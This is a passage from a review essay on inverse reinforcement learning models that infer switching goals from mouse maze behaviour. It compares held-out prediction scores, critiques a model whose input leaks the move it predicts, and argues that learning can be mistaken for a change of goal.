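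Ke and colleagues divided the thirsty mice's records into 238 stretches of 500 moves, without selecting similar routes first. Both kinds of memory improved predictions on held-out data. With three goals, the maps again looked like goals of water, home and exploration, and visits to the port usually came near the end of a water segment. In the exploration mode, leaving the port was worth 1.0, staying there 0.4, and arriving from elsewhere 0.7. Adding a fourth goal mostly split the exploration map into two similar ones.

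Habits of movement are a simpler explanation than goals for why the previous position matters. Rosenberg and colleagues found that exploring mice strongly prefer to keep going rather than turn back, and tend to alternate left and right turns. A reward that depends on the previous position can reproduce such habits, and would improve predictions even if the mice had no goal that involved that position. SWIRL's predictions were best when it used the current position and the three before it, which is about as far back as Rosenberg and colleagues found an influence on the mice's turns. Their simulated walker, which had four turning biases and no goals, explained 51% of the variation in how often the non-thirsty mice visited different dead ends. Some of the behaviour that reward models attribute to a desire to explore may therefore come from turning habits.

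### How much the extra goals improve prediction

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) gives the clearest figures, from applying its model, PRISM, to the same 238 stretches. A recurrent neural network takes the record as input and assigns probabilities to the intentions at each step, so the observer doesn't have to decide how much history matters. The last column shows each score as a typical probability for the move the mouse made.

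| Model | Number of rewards | Held-out log-likelihood per move | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1 | −0.871 | 42% |
| PRISM | 2 | −0.760 | 47% |
| PRISM | 3 | −0.646 | 52% |
| PRISM | 6 | −0.521 | 59% |
| SWIRL | 3 | −0.73 | 48% |

PRISM's scores with several rewards are probably too high. As Sheng and colleagues describe it, the network's input at each step includes the move made at that step, so it picks an intention using the very move that the intention is supposed to predict. With one intention that always predicts a left turn and another that always predicts a right turn, the network could score perfectly on a mouse that turns at random. The single-reward score doesn't have this problem, and neither does SWIRL's score, because SWIRL predicts each move from earlier ones. The rise from 42% to 48% is therefore the safer estimate of the gain from switching goals.

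The scores also don't determine how many goals there are, since PRISM's scores kept improving up to six goals, the most that Sheng and colleagues tried. They chose three because the improvement slowed after that and three goals were easy to name.

They also ran PRISM on recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. It divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling, with sharp boundaries that were consistent across objects. But someone who moves a pot across a table has the same goal throughout, and these segments are stages of a single plan. Like dynamic IRL, PRISM computes each policy as though its reward will last forever, so it has to describe a plan with several stages as several goals.

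### When a better map looks like a stronger desire

All these models assume that the animal acts almost optimally for its current goal. Ashwood and colleagues list their use of a Boltzmann policy as a limitation but consider it a common choice. Ke and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the mice learned the best route to water within the first hour.

If the assumption fails, learning is misinterpreted as a change of goal. Suppose a mouse is equally thirsty all night. At first it doesn't know the maze and picks each of the three options at a junction a third of the time. Later, 75% of its walks to the port are perfect, so if it is equally reliable at all six junctions, it chooses correctly about 95% of the time at each. Under a Boltzmann policy, this means the correct turn was worth no more than the others at the start and is now worth 3.7 more than either of them. Dynamic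 IRL has no separate setting for how reliably the mouse acts on its goals. Greater reliability can only be represented by larger weights, so the result would be an inference that the mouse had come to want water much more.

With a switching model, the observer would instead mistake a lost animal for one whose goal had changed. In the example above, the observer concluded from two steps away from the port that a thirsty mouse had become tired, but a thirsty mouse that was lost would take the same steps.

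An observer of the recordings could mistake learning for a change in goals. Rosenberg and colleagues count all time in the maze as exploration unless the mouse is walking directly to the water port or the exit. For the thirsty mice, exploration fell from 92% to 75% of that time over the night, as direct trips to the port and back became more common. The mice may simply have learned the way, since a mouse searching for the port counts as exploring until it can walk straight there. An observer who attributed the change to their goals would conclude that they grew more interested in water over the night, even though they kept drinking.

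Ashwood and colleagues' method of selecting similar trajectories happened to exclude about the first 25 from each animal, which they welcomed because they weren't studying learning. All the thirsty mice had found the port within 17 trips, so the exclusion removes much of the problem, including for Zhu and colleagues, who used the same selection. But it doesn't show how far learning alone moves the weights. Fitting the model to the excluded trajectories would have shown that.

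Ke and colleagues started from the raw record, and their argument applies only after the first hour. Even then, a mouse could know the route from the entrance without knowing the whole maze. One mouse began to take long direct routes to the port only after 43 minutes in the maze, and the mice spent less than half of the night there. Ke and colleagues themselves suggest that longer histories improve predictions because a mouse may not know the whole maze. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with treating the mouse as nearly optimal.

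### Rewards that the experimenter moves

Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice in a task where the experimenter does control the goal. Water comes from either a left or a right spout, and changes sides once the mouse is choosing well. The model's state consists of the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes. With three intentions, it found the following:

| Intention | After a reward | After an error | Correct choices |
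|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Usually stays | Usually switches | 86% |
| Disengaged | Usually stays | Chooses at random | 64% |
| Exploration | Usually switches | Usually switches | 56% |

The exploration intention appeared mostly right after the water changed sides and lasted only a few trials. Presumably the mice wanted water throughout, and only their knowledge of its location changed. Zhu and colleagues describe this intention as a kind of learning strategy, which seems right, but their model represents it as a separate reward.

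The experiment's baseline, an approximate control, was a forgetting Q-learning model in which the reward is always water and only the estimated values of the two sides change. Zhu and colleagues report that models with several intentions predicted held-out choices substantially better than models with one. That is evidence against one simple learning rule with a fixed reward, but it doesn't rule out richer rules, and a model with a separate choice probability for each of 64 possible histories can imitate many of them.

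In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) allow goals either to switch or to change gradually with experience. They found that mice switched between a few objectives while hunting crickets. They also inferred how mice's internal rewards changed as the animals learned a labyrinth with cues. The models predicted held-out actions and generated realistic behaviour in both cases, but a model of a mouse with fixed goals and growing knowledge of the labyrinth might do so too.

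An animal's knowledge of its surroundings probably grows even without reward. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) recorded mice in a three-dimensional labyrinth that the experimenters could rearrange. Their modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward, while the animal builds a model of its surroundings. A mouse's behaviour can therefore change a great deal before it has had a reward to seek again.

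Studies of people raise the same difficulty. In *Fostering human learning in sequential decision-making*, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs to reach a target arrangement. The researchers treated the players as noisily optimal and inferred separate rewards for those given no feedback, numerical feedback, or numerical feedback and a sub-goal. Everyone had been told the target, so differences between the inferred rewards may show which positions people recognised as useful steps, which would help a teacher, rather than a difference in what the groups wanted.

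### Whether inferred goals track bodily need

The water map appeared only in the thirsty group, but that was also the only group whose port gave water, so the difference doesn't establish that the models detect thirst. A thirsty mouse has no reason to keep visiting a dry port, so the map might have been missing from the second group even if those mice had been thirsty.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) adds little on this point. It reports labyrinth maps that agree closely with earlier ones and with a map drawn by hand, but its method uses a division of the record into tasks taken from earlier work.

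Brain recordings offer a more independent check. Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena while dopamine was recorded in part of the striatum. States and actions were types of movement, such as sniffing, grooming and pausing. The model with five goals predicted better than standard models that describe movement without rewards. Two goals that favoured pausing became more common over time, in line with earlier reports that the mice slowed down. For the five goals, the correlations between inferred reward and dopamine were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27, so even the best accounts for less than a quarter of the variation. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which infers a distribution of rewards instead of an average, found a correlation of about 0.3 on the same kind of data. These results suggest that the inferred rewards are related to the brain's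 reward signals, but they don't show that a goal named "thirsty" or "tired" corresponds to thirst or fatigue.

### Data that could separate goals from knowledge

A useful test would be to apply the models to animals whose goal is known and check whether the inferred goal changes when only the animals' knowledge improves. Suitable recordings already exist in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*. Eight mice first learned in a small maze that a cue marks the reward's location, then worked through four larger mazes, taking fewer unnecessary steps in each as they gained experience. Because the cue identifies the goal on every trial, any growth in the inferred desire to reach it during the early sessions would give a rough measure of the error that learning causes.

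Rosenberg and colleagues' own data contain a smaller test. After several hours, they rotated the maze by 180 degrees for four mice and kept the water where it had been. The mice still found it, but they visited the dead end on the opposite side 1.8 times as often as before and collected water at 0.7 times the earlier rate. The experimenters did nothing to change their thirst. If a model fitted to the hours before and after the rotation infers a weaker desire for water and a new liking for the opposite dead end, those inferred changes reflect the mice's confusion, not their preferences.

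To test the opposite case, an experimenter could wait until mice know the maze well and then change their thirst by letting some of them drink freely before a session. The amount a mouse drinks when offered water in its cage would measure its need independently of its route, and the inferred water weight should follow that measure across sessions. The experimenter could also change the port's 90-second delay. If the water goal returned sooner after a drink when the delay was shorter, in equally thirsty mice, the inferred goal would reflect what the mice expected to find at the port.
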